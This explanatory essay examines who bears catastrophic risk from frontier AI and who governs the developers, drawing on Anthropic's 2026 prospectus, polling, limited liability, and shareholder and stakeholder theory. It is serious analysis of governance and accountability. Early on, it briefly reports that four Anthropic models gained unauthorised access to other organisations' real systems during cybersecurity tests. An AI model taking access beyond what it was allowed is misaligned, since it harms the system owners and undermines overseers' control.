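# Who bears catastrophic AI risk and who governs the companies that create it

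## Who would bear the losses from an AI catastrophe, and who decides how much risk to run?

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who runs a company, who can overrule them, and whose interests they must serve. At most companies, these rules matter mainly to owners, managers, staff and lenders, but they matter to far more people when the company is a frontier developer, one that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Leaders of several frontier developers have warned that the technology carries catastrophic risk, meaning a small or uncertain chance of harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. Most of the people harmed would have no vote, job or contract at the company that caused the catastrophe.

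On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, filed its prospectus, the disclosure that a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The cover pages of the same filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), show that seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and that a trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors. The board's committee on safety and risk had two members at the time of filing, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*: the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis and a former White House official. This small group and the executives who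 answer to it decide whether to release a new model, and Congress has passed no law giving that decision to anyone else.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI. Some of Anthropic's warnings describe events that have already happened. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company also conceded that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

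However, the length of a warning is a poor guide to how seriously a company takes a danger. Lawyers have good reason to list whatever might go wrong, because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it mentions existential risk only briefly, and that the company plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound normal.

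On either reading, a prospectus is limited by its purpose, which is to protect people who buy shares. Chakravorti (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing presents harms "as they might become a cost to Anthropic". Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, wants the company to publish a second document on the harm its products could do to everyone else. Anthropic does warn in the existing filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the damage exceeds what the company and its insurers can pay, the people harmed bear the remaining losses, because shareholders are not legally liable for a company's debts.

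### The people at risk

An AI catastrophe could harm people in every country, including those with no AI industry and no influence over American or Chinese regulators, whether or not they deal with the company that causes it. About a third of those at risk are children. In the longer term, the people at risk also include those not yet born, who would inherit a ruined society or, if humanity went extinct, never live.

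Investors, employees and customers also belong to this group, because an engineered pandemic would not spare them. Unlike the others, they also have a relationship with the company that they entered by agreement. An investor can read the risk factors, decide what price justifies the risk, and sell later. An employee receives a salary, and often shares, and can resign, while a customer can cancel. They all accepted some exposure on terms, and they can get the company's attention by threatening to leave.

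Selling shares ends an investor's financial exposure but doesn't reduce the physical danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, is as exposed to an AI catastrophe as before. But Coxon had a job to give up, and the resignation made news, whereas a farmer in Bangladesh has nothing comparable to withdraw.

Smaller harms from AI already follow this pattern. With the charity Oxfam, Chakravorti has compiled a register of 103 AI risks drawn from investigations, court proceedings, media and technical reports. It covers costs that people have borne "mostly without consent or return", such as those to a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. For frontier models, "without return" is open to dispute. Anthropic's founders told investors that they started the company to help the world gain AI's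 benefits as well as avoid its dangers, and if AI yields new medicines, people who never invested in it will live longer. The lack of consent is harder to answer, because someone else decides when the possible cures justify the risk of catastrophe, and that person may have a fortune at stake in the decision.

### How large the risk is

Nobody can measure the chance of an event that has never happened, so every figure here is a personal judgement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts the week Coxon resigned, when the researcher accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. The colleague, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's alignment science work (research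 on making AI systems act as their makers intend). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, added in its newsletter that month that Hubinger's figure covers the next decade and that Hubinger considers current models low-risk.

Researchers in the wider field have given lower but widely varying estimates. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and more than a third gave 10% or more. The survey predates the models of 2025 and 2026, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think today. The figures also measure different things, because extinction within ten years is a much narrower event than a permanent loss of power at any date.

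The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions absorb new technology slowly, which leaves time to correct mistakes. They regard a catastrophic loss of control as speculative and object to drastic policies based on probabilities that nobody can ground in evidence. President Trump has dismissed the alarm on other grounds, answering that "whoever wins AI, wins" when Amodei and other industry leaders called in September 2026 for a more moderate pace of development.

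The question of control seems to matter even if most of this dispute remains unsettled. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance to eight million. The sceptics are right that these figures are guesses, because the probabilities are guesses. But any decision to release a model involves such a guess, even if no one writes it down, and at present the decision rests on the developer's guess.

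### Who the public thinks should decide

American pollsters asked the public many questions about AI in 2026, but few about who should be in charge of it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters that came close. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development. That contrast makes the public an easy choice, and it leaves out regulators, courts and independent experts. The sponsor also had an interest in the result, since it was a new organisation of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI safety law. According to *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026), Bores then lost a congressional primary in which a campaign group with funding from OpenAI's president spent more than $7.6 million against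 him. The voters polled ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll based on interviews with 1,202 adults in late September, provides better evidence. Of those interviewed, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked about requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favour and 9% opposed.

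These numbers vary a good deal with the wording of the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The lowest and highest figures come from surveys only days apart. CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults what AI companies should do about the speed of research and development, and 55% chose slowing down or stopping. Quinnipiac offered the choice of slowing or stopping "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose it. The added condition probably explains much of the gap. In a single survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the framing (*The AI Safety Majority*).

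Distrust of the companies does not translate into trust in politicians. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarised a poll of 2,140 adults in which about eight in ten wanted the US government to give priority to keeping AI under human control. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. Most people also don't seem eager to take part themselves. In the survey behind Fathom's *AI Governance*, only 43% called community input into AI decisions "very important", which put it among the public's lower priorities. The firmest finding across these polls is that people want someone independent of the developers to set limits, with weaker support for giving the public a direct say.

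All of these polls surveyed only American adults. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so the polls leave out the views of nearly all the people at risk.

### Five powers over a company

A shareholder owns a share, or slice, of a company but usually does not run it. Shareholders elect a board of directors, perhaps five to fifteen people with the legal authority to manage the company, and the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss that person. The law and the company's charter distribute five governance rights. A block of flats run jointly by its owners offers a familiar example of each.

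- To choose directors. The flat owners elect the committee that manages the building, as shareholders elect a board. Votes need not be equal: some companies issue shares with ten votes each and others with none.
- To block decisions. If the building's rules require every owner's consent to sell the shared garden, one owner can stop the sale. In a company, certain shareholders may hold a veto over a merger or a change to the charter.
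- To get information. An owner can ask to see the building's accounts. Shareholders can inspect some company records, and a listed company must publish regular reports that anyone may read.
- To sue. An owner can take the committee to court for letting the roof decay. This takes standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court, and a judge will dismiss even a well-founded complaint from someone who lacks it.
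- To receive money. If the owners sell the building, each gets a portion of the price. Shareholders receive dividends and whatever remains once the company has paid everyone else.

A pedestrian who walks past the building every day can sue if a loose tile falls and injures them, and may collect damages. Before it falls, the pedestrian has no vote on the committee, no veto over its budget, no access to the surveyor's report and, in most cases, no standing to demand repairs. The people at risk from AI are in roughly this position, but with a worse remedy, because damages repair little after mass deaths, and after an extinction nobody would be left to claim or award them. For the gravest harms, the rights to choose directors, block decisions, get information and sue for an order to stop therefore matter most, because people can use them in advance. Damages matter more for disasters that leave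 survivors and a company able to pay.

Buying shares in the leading AI developers would give the people at risk little influence, because a few people or a single body control each company. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, and SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anyone with savings and a brokerage account can now buy shares in both companies, but most of the world's people have neither. The table shows who controlled each developer in December 2026.

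| Developer | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors; the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet owns it; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes |
| xAI | SpaceX owns it; Elon Musk holds a majority of SpaceX's votes |
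| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes |

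## Why do shareholders hold the votes, and does the reason survive catastrophic risk?

Employees, lenders, suppliers and customers all have a stake in a company, yet in most countries only the shareholders elect its directors. The usual defence of this arrangement is that it benefits society as a whole. *The End of History for Corporate Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2001) gives shareholders' interests no greater weight than anyone else's, but argues that shareholder control is the best way to make companies serve society. This defence depends on whether shareholders who pursue their own gain will usually choose what is best for everyone. They probably will if the company is a bakery, but the defence is less convincing when a company can cause far more harm than it could ever pay for.

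### The standard argument

Shareholders are a company's residual claimants, meaning they receive what remains after it has paid everyone else. If a decision raises the company's income by $10 million, the extra money belongs to the shareholders, because contracts fix the wages and the interest on loans. If the decision loses $10 million instead, the shareholders bear the loss, at least while the company can still pay its bills.

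Contracts cannot settle in advance everything a company will have to decide, so someone must have discretion over the rest. In *Voting in Corporate Law*, the legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel (1983) argued that it should go to the residual claimants, who are usually the shareholders. In their later book, quoted by Hedge Fund Alpha, they wrote that shareholders have the right incentives because they "receive most of the marginal gains and incur most of the marginal costs". Lenders would turn down too many risky projects because they do not share in the profits, and employees might vote to keep a failing factory open. According to Hayden and Bodie, the book also presented shareholders as the most economically vulnerable participants in a company and as united in wanting to grow richer.

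Hansmann and Kraakman also argue that contracts and regulation can substantially protect people other than shareholders. Workers have labour contracts and health and safety law, consumers have product safety rules, and the general public has environmental law and the right to sue after a mass accident. Even where this protection is imperfect, they argue, making the board answer to more groups creates more problems than it solves. Their main example is Germany, where employees elect half of the supervisory board at large companies. They think people with such different interests govern badly together, which often leaves the board weak or paralysed.

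*Corporate law and Residual Claimants* points out that employees, creditors, suppliers, customers and the tax authorities, like shareholders, gain when a company does well and suffer when it does badly. This weakens the argument for giving shareholders the votes but doesn't overturn it, because most of these other groups can protect themselves by contract, and a government can change the law.

The people at risk from AI have no such contract. A developer could not negotiate with eight billion people over how much danger they will accept and at what price, and most of them have never heard of the company. That leaves regulation to protect them. The European Union and some American states have placed duties on frontier developers, but Congress has given no agency the power to stop a dangerous release. A farmer in Bangladesh has to rely on laws made by governments that Bangladeshis do not elect.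 The companies and their owners can also spend money to influence those laws, as the campaign against Alex Bores showed. The premise about contracts and regulation therefore fails here, and the rest of the argument relies on it.

Near the end of their essay, Hansmann and Kraakman concede part of this problem. They write that the law protects the victims of corporate accidents badly because "neither markets nor politics works well" for them. Victims cannot bargain beforehand with a company that they don't know will injure them, and they don't organise politically because accidents strike more or less at random and few people expect to be next. The essay treats these victims as a limited exception, "tort victims aside", where a tort is a wrongful harm for which the injured person can sue. But nearly everyone is a potential victim of a company that could cause a global catastrophe.

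Until effective regulation exists, the standard argument doesn't establish that shareholder control serves the people at risk. It doesn't follow that outsiders should vote for directors. Hansmann and Kraakman could answer that the remedy for weak regulation is stronger regulation, and their warning about divided boards would still apply. Stakeholder theory, by contrast, holds that directors should answer to everyone a company affects.

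### Who pays when a company cannot

Limited liability, the rule that shareholders do not owe the company's debts, makes the problem worse. England extended the rule to ordinary companies in 1855, and by about 1900 every major commercial country had something similar. The rule lets thousands of strangers put money into a business without risking their homes. Its defenders have generally accepted some extra risk-taking because the rule helps companies raise capital.

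Easterbrook and Fischel assign discretion to shareholders because they bear most of the marginal costs. But shareholders bear each additional dollar of damages only until the company has lost everything, after which the victims bear it. Since victims bear the marginal costs of a catastrophe, the same reasoning implies that shareholders have the weakest claim to decide on the risks that could do the most harm.

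Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they cannot pay what a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows how this affects their choices before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of harm the same as one that causes $30,000, because either one takes everything. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million, deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility might build the plant when it shouldn't, and might also spend too little on safety.

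A short calculation shows how large the second effect is. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the harm if one occurs. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. An injurer who has assets *y*, smaller than *L*, and cares only about average outcomes will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. They stop spending on care when another dollar would reduce their own expected losses by only a dollar. If they have $30,000 of assets and could cause $100,000 of harm, that last dollar still reduces total expected harm by about $3.33, so they fail to take some precautions that are well worth their cost.

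The calculation assumes strict liability, under which anyone who causes harm must pay for it. Under a negligence rule, people who took proper care owe nothing. Shavell found that this gives people a stronger incentive to be careful, unless their assets are very small. The negligence rule works less well when nobody knows what proper care involves, which is often the case with a new AI model. It also does nothing to discourage a dangerous activity that a company carries out carefully.

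Insurance only partly solves the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else, so it may be sensible for them to buy little or none. Full cover would make a company face the whole expected cost of its activity if the insurer could check its precautions and price them. But insurers may be unable to offer that much cover, as Anthropic has acknowledged.

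In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman applied this reasoning to companies and showed that a hazardous business can be worth owning even when its value to society is negative. They also argued that limited liability can encourage a company to grow too large if it runs a small risk of damage far beyond its own value. Their example was Bhopal, the Indian city where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. They proposed making shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings, so that an owner of 1% would owe 1% of any unpaid damages. Even then, bankruptcy would limit what each shareholder paid, and private fortunes could cover the damages from few of the catastrophes that AI developers warn about.

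How often companies exploit limited liability is harder to establish. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a study which found that small firms had multiplied unusually fast in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980. The researchers concluded that most of these firms were trying to avoid liability, but they inferred that motive from the growth in their numbers. LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* cites an estimate that the rule costs the American economy 20% of its output. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the rule's defenders, who often say that large companies seldom leave accident victims unpaid. But a record of ordinary accidents can't show whether victims would be paid after an unprecedented AI disaster.

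### A worked example

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion is deciding whether to release a new model. The release has a 99% chance of going well and adding $300 billion to the company's value. It has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys the company and does $100 trillion of harm to outsiders, a little less than the world produces in a year. The figures are invented, and the example leaves out benefits to outsiders for the moment.

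| Outcome | Shareholders | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release goes well (99%) | +$300 billion | 0 | +$300 billion |
| Catastrophe (1%) | −$1.5 trillion | −$100 trillion | −$101.5 trillion |
| Average, weighted by probability | +$282 billion | −$1 trillion | −$718 billion |

Directors who served only the shareholders' financial interests would release the model. The shareholders' expected gain of $282 billion would be the same whether the catastrophe did $2 trillion of harm or $1,000 trillion, because they would lose $1.5 trillion in either case. They would expect to gain at any probability of catastrophe below about 17%. For everyone together, the release is worthwhile only if the probability is below about 0.3%.

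A successful release could also greatly benefit people who own no shares. If they gained about $725 billion whenever the release went well, the total for everyone would rise from −$718 billion to zero, and any larger gain would make it positive.

There is some reason to expect a much larger benefit to everyone else. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy had captured only about 2% of the value their innovations created, while most of the rest went to consumers. If the same applied here, a $300 billion gain for the company would come with $14.7 trillion for everyone else, and the release would be worth almost $14 trillion to the world on average. In this example, the average value to the world is positive if the company captures less than about 29% of the value it creates.

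There are good reasons for caution about applying Nordhaus's 2% to AI. It is an average for ordinary innovations between 1948 and 2001, none of which threatened human survival. The calculation should also count only the benefits that the world would otherwise have missed. If a safer version of the same model could arrive a year later, releasing the dangerous one now gains only a year of benefits. Even with the 2% figure, the total turns negative again when the probability of catastrophe reaches about 13%. That is within the range Dario Amodei has given for AI destroying humanity, although he was describing the technology as a whole and not a single release.

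So reasonable people can disagree about whether such a release would be good for the world. But the shareholders' figure is $282 billion whether outsiders stand to lose a trillion dollars on average or gain many trillions. We therefore can't infer from the shareholders' willingness to go ahead whether everyone else should want them to.

Shareholders would also choose too little safety in the version with large benefits. Suppose that $50 billion of extra testing would halve the risk, from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would save shareholders about $9 billion on average, so they would refuse to pay for it, even though it would save outsiders at least $500 billion. Even people who are confident that AI will do far more good than harm therefore have a reason to want someone other than the shareholders to decide how carefully a company proceeds. A positive total also doesn't show how the gains and losses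 are distributed, and people who died in the catastrophe would receive none of the gains.

### Shareholders have lives and consciences

The table ignores the shareholders' own risk of death. Suppose the 1% outcome killed everyone. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, and at $10 million, a 1% chance of death is equivalent to losing $100,000. Each shareholder in the example expects to gain about 19% of the value of their shares. By this measure, anyone with less than about $530,000 in the company should oppose the release, which would include most people who own shares through a pension.

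The people who control frontier developers own far more than that. A founder with $20 billion of shares would expect to gain nearly $4 billion. This does not prove that founders will be reckless, since someone so rich may have little use for more money and a strong wish to stay alive. But fear of death restrains people only as far as they believe in the danger, and a founder may sincerely think the risk is a hundredth of what others estimate. Fear also restrains people much less in a race. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, a company that holds back loses its profit and barely improves anyone's chance of survival.

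Many shareholders also care about more than money. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) argues that companies should follow their owners' wishes, including their ethical ones, rather than simply raise the share price. The paper responds to the economist Milton Friedman, who held that companies should make money within the rules and leave good causes to individuals and governments. Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman about charity, because a shareholder can donate a dividend just as well as a company can donate its profits. They disagree when the profit and the harm come from the same act. If Walmart sells high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings, its shareholders may not be able to undo the damage by donating their profits to gun control. An AI catastrophe would be a more extreme case, since shareholders could not reverse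 it by donating their dividends.

In their model, each shareholder gives harm to others a weight λ between 0 and 1. Shareholders vote for the less harmful option if the profit they would give up is smaller than λ times the harm they would prevent. In the worked example without outside benefits, blocking the release means giving up $282 billion to prevent an expected $1 trillion of harm. Shareholders would therefore vote against the release if they valued a dollar of harm to strangers at more than about 28 cents of their own money. That seems a fairly modest amount of altruism, which many people might have.

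However, Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders apply this weight only to decisions for which they feel responsible. The same person who would vote against a harmful policy will pay full price for shares in a company that has already adopted it. Shareholders' concern for others therefore affects a decision only if they get to vote on it, and companies do not normally let them vote on whether to release a product. Where a founder is in control, the outcome in the model depends on the founder's own λ, so the people at risk would have to rely on the founder's kindness rather than on a right.

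Hart and Zingales favour shareholder votes on company policy. ProMarket explains that mutual and pension funds would cast most of these votes in practice, with investors choosing a fund that reflects their values. Hart and Zingales observe in *The New Corporate Governance* that shareholders have already pressed some companies to act in ways that may reduce their market value. Such votes could make a difference at a company with dispersed owners, but none of the leading American developers has dispersed ownership.

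### Investors who own a little of everything

Large funds may have a financial reason to oppose catastrophic risk, whatever their values. An index fund buys shares in hundreds or thousands of companies to match the market. The fund loses little if one company fails, but it has no protection from a shock that hits all of them. Gordon (2022) argues in *Systematic Stewardship* that such funds should therefore stop trying to improve individual companies and use their votes to reduce risks to the entire economy. For example, a fund might support a large bank's managers against an activist investor who wants the bank to take bigger risks, because the failure of one big bank can reduce the value of every other holding. Gordon names climate change, financial instability and social instability as the main dangers. The legal scholar Madison Condon made a similar argument in 2020 about funds that own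 both oil companies and the businesses that climate change will damage.

An AI catastrophe would fit Gordon's description of a systematic risk. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company in the world, including the developer in the worked example. Its share of the developer's expected gain is $2.8 billion. If more than about $28 trillion of the $100 trillion in harm fell on the other companies it owns, the fund's expected loss would exceed its expected gain, and it should oppose the release.

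But a portfolio contains only some of what people stand to lose. An engineered pandemic that killed tens of millions of people in poor countries might do little lasting damage to the world's stock markets. Gordon raises a related doubt about funds with a stake in the whole economy, which some campaigners call "universal owners". The people whose money these funds invest have interests apart from their portfolios, and share ownership is very unequal. Because diversified investors also own companies that would benefit from using AI, they might support a risky release more eagerly than the developer's other shareholders.

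Their interests can still conflict with those of a single company. ICCR (2025), a coalition of religious and other investors, notes that a company may improve its short-term results by tolerating pollution or the abuse of workers, while the rest of the economy bears the costs. A lawsuit against Meta concerned what directors must do when this happens.

The plaintiff was James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder and well-known corporate governance campaigner. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that urges investors to protect the whole market, supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024). McRitchie argued that sensible investors diversify, and that directors who owe duties to "stockholders" must therefore consider how their decisions affect the whole economy. The complaint relied on press reports of Meta's internal research, including a finding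 that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. It also contrasted the $5 billion Meta said it had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent on share buybacks in 2021.

Meta's ownership suited McRitchie's argument. Institutional investors, most of them broadly diversified, held 75% of the publicly traded shares. Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the equity, but shares with ten votes each gave him majority control. McRitchie alleged that because so much of Zuckerberg's wealth was in Meta, he gained when the company prospered at the economy's expense, while most other shareholders lost.

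Vice Chancellor Laster, a judge of the Delaware court that specialises in company law, dismissed the case in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, a principle he considered so basic that no earlier Delaware decision had needed to state it. McRitchie had proposed applying the wider duty first to companies with an outsized effect on the economy, but Laster found that the court was not free to do so. At this stage he had to assume that the complaint's factual claims were true, so he did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone. He ruled that even if Meta had enriched itself at the expense of the wider economy, this would not by itself breach its directors' duties to diversified shareholders.

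Funds are still free to vote against risks to the rest of their portfolios. Laster also noted that Delaware law allows a company to write a duty to diversified investors into its charter. But changing a charter normally requires the approval of the board and a majority of the votes, which at Meta means persuading Zuckerberg. The duty would also be owed only to shareholders, so the farmer in Bangladesh would still have no standing to enforce it.

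## What does stakeholder theory offer people who have no dealings with the company?

Stakeholder theory concerns what a company owes to people other than its shareholders. The best-known definition of a stakeholder, from R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984), is "any group or individual who can affect or is affected by" an organisation's pursuit of its purpose. By this definition, a farmer in Bangladesh is a stakeholder in every frontier developer. Supporters of the theory disagree about what this implies.

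Some stakeholder theorists claim only that managers should treat employees, customers and neighbours well because doing so is profitable. Others think directors may, or must, protect these groups even when shareholders lose by it. The most demanding view is that stakeholders should hold power themselves, through board seats or standing to sue. A chief executive who promises to serve all stakeholders could mean any of these, but only the last would give the people at risk a governance right.

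### Treating people well because it pays

Freeman wrote for managers, whose plans can fail if they ignore a group that can obstruct them. In 1995 Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston separated this practical advice from the moral claim that stakeholders' interests matter in their own right, and argued that the moral claim was the foundation of the theory. They counted people as stakeholders if a company's actions might harm or benefit them, whether or not the company had any use for them, so their definition includes the people at risk from an AI catastrophe.

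Stakeholder theory's practical advice does little for people who have no dealings with the company. Since 2006, British company law has required directors to consider employees, suppliers, the community and the environment, but in order to make the company succeed for its shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, point out that directors who cared only about long-term profit would already make the same decisions. Listening to stakeholders can be useful. Gadinis, in *A Test of Stakeholder Capitalism*, used interviews to examine how their feedback helped companies during the COVID-19 pandemic, for example when customers of the telecoms company Millicom were in financial distress. But a company listens to customers because it needs their money, and it needs nothing from people who have no dealings with it. An AI developer that prevents accidents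 to avoid frightening its customers may still neglect any harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

### The board as referee

*A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (Blair and Stout, 1999) gives a reason for directors to consider people other than shareholders. Suppose an engineer spends five years learning to run one company's computing systems. Much of that knowledge is worthless elsewhere, so the company could later hold down the engineer's pay. An engineer who foresees this may not bother to learn. Economists call such a commitment firm-specific because its value is hard to recover outside the firm. Shareholders, managers and sometimes lenders or a local community make similar commitments.

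Dividing the proceeds is difficult because nobody can tell how much each person contributed to a joint product. If team members fix their portions in advance, each can slack off and still collect. If they wait until the money arrives, they may waste much of it fighting over who gets what. Blair and Stout's solution is for everyone to hand control to a board that none of them commands. The board coordinates the work, divides the gains and settles disputes. Blair and Stout thought this explained why American law gives directors so much freedom from shareholders. *Team Production Revisited* (2021) maintains that the theory still describes the law well, although shareholders have gained a good deal of power since it was proposed.

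The people at risk are not members of this team. *The Normative Desirability of The Mediating Hierarch* (2015) describes the board's task under the theory as mediating among stakeholders who have made firm-specific investments, and the farmer has made none. Blair and Stout wrote that a board must meet each member's minimum demands to hold the coalition together. An engineer can resign and a lender can refuse the next loan, but the farmer never joined the coalition and so cannot leave it.

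In *Stakeholder Theory and A Principle of Fairness* (1997), Robert Phillips used fairness to draw a similar line. He argued that those who voluntarily accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe something to the people whose contributions make it possible. This gives a company obligations to its workers and suppliers without making everyone on Earth a stakeholder. Some of the people at risk might also qualify, because developers trained their models on text that a vast number of people wrote. But contributing text would give them a stronger claim to payment than to control over safety, and the principle would not cover people who have published nothing or are not yet born.

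Companies can still owe something to people outside the scheme. A driver owes care to pedestrians who have never helped the driver, and an AI developer has a duty not to kill strangers, whether or not they have helped it. But that duty comes from ordinary morality and law, and neither Phillips's principle nor team production gives strangers a part in running the company.

### Whose claims managers notice

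Managers may also fail to notice people to whom they owe a great deal. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) predicted how much priority managers would give a group from three attributes. A group has power if it can make the company do something it otherwise would not. It has legitimacy if society regards its claim as proper, and urgency if the claim is important and cannot wait. They predicted low priority for a group with one attribute, moderate priority with two and high priority with all three. An investor who could refuse to supply the next $10 billion has all three.

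The people at risk have a legitimate claim, since few people would dispute a stranger's interest in staying alive. The claim is also urgent if dangerous models may arrive soon, although those who expect slow progress would say there is time. But the people at risk lack power. Mitchell and colleagues called such groups "dependent" because they need someone else's power to get what they want. Their example was the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, after which residents of the Alaskan coast relied on the state government and the courts to act for them. That help came after the spill, whereas the people at risk from AI would need someone to act before the damage.

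### A principle that includes everyone

The all-affected principle in democratic theory gives people who have no dealings with the company a stronger claim. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, define it as the principle that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the ordinary wish for a say in decisions that significantly affect one's life. Most democracies give votes to the citizens of a territory, but this principle would give affected people a say wherever they live, without their having to invest, cooperate or threaten anyone.

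In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued for the principle from a puzzle about how democracies begin. A group cannot vote on who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who could vote. He suggested that territorial boundaries are defensible only because neighbours' interests tend to be linked. If so, who gets a vote should depend on whose interests are at stake.

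It is hard to say whose interests a decision affects. Suppose a council is considering a dam that would flood a village outside its borders. If only people affected by the final decision may vote, the villagers qualify if the council builds the dam but perhaps not if it rejects the plan. Nobody could know who was entitled to vote until the vote was over. Goodin therefore counted everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepted that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who could vote. Goodin's earlier paper also considered restricting what a group may decide, so that its decisions affect only its own members.

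Critics object that a principle for deciding whom to include is useless if it includes everyone. This objection has less force when a decision could kill everyone, because the whole world is at risk. It is harder to decide how likely the harm must be before it entitles people to a vote. A release with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would add a risk to each person that regulators often treat as negligible, yet across eight billion people it would amount to 8,000 expected deaths. Requiring a global vote on every such risk might hold up a great deal of ordinary research, but never requiring one would let a company take many small risks that added up to a large one.

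Voters might also have unequal stakes. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses whether people should have more voting power on decisions that affect them more. Extinction would kill everyone, which favours equal votes, although a child would lose more years than a pensioner. Some theorists would give votes only to people who must obey a decision. That would exclude the people at risk, since a company that releases a model does not order them to do anything.

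Robert Nozick, a philosopher who favoured a minimal state, doubted that being affected by a decision gives anyone a vote on it. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice will deeply affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. One natural reply, which seems correct, is that the men have no right to marry her, whereas strangers do have a right not to be killed. The argument for a vote then depends on the right to life rather than on being affected. Traffic law protects that right without letting pedestrians vote on each journey, so good regulation of AI companies might protect it too. The case for giving outsiders some say in the company's decisions is stronger where regulation is weak.

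### What directors did when the law let them consider others

In the 1980s and 1990s, when investors were buying companies against their managers' wishes, most American states passed "constituency statutes" that allow directors to consider the interests of groups other than shareholders, especially in a sale. Managers lobbied for these laws partly to protect their own jobs. Bebchuk and Tallarita found that 31 of the 32 statutes in force at the end of 2019 named employees, 13 named society and two named the environment. Fourteen let directors consider any other group or factor they thought relevant.

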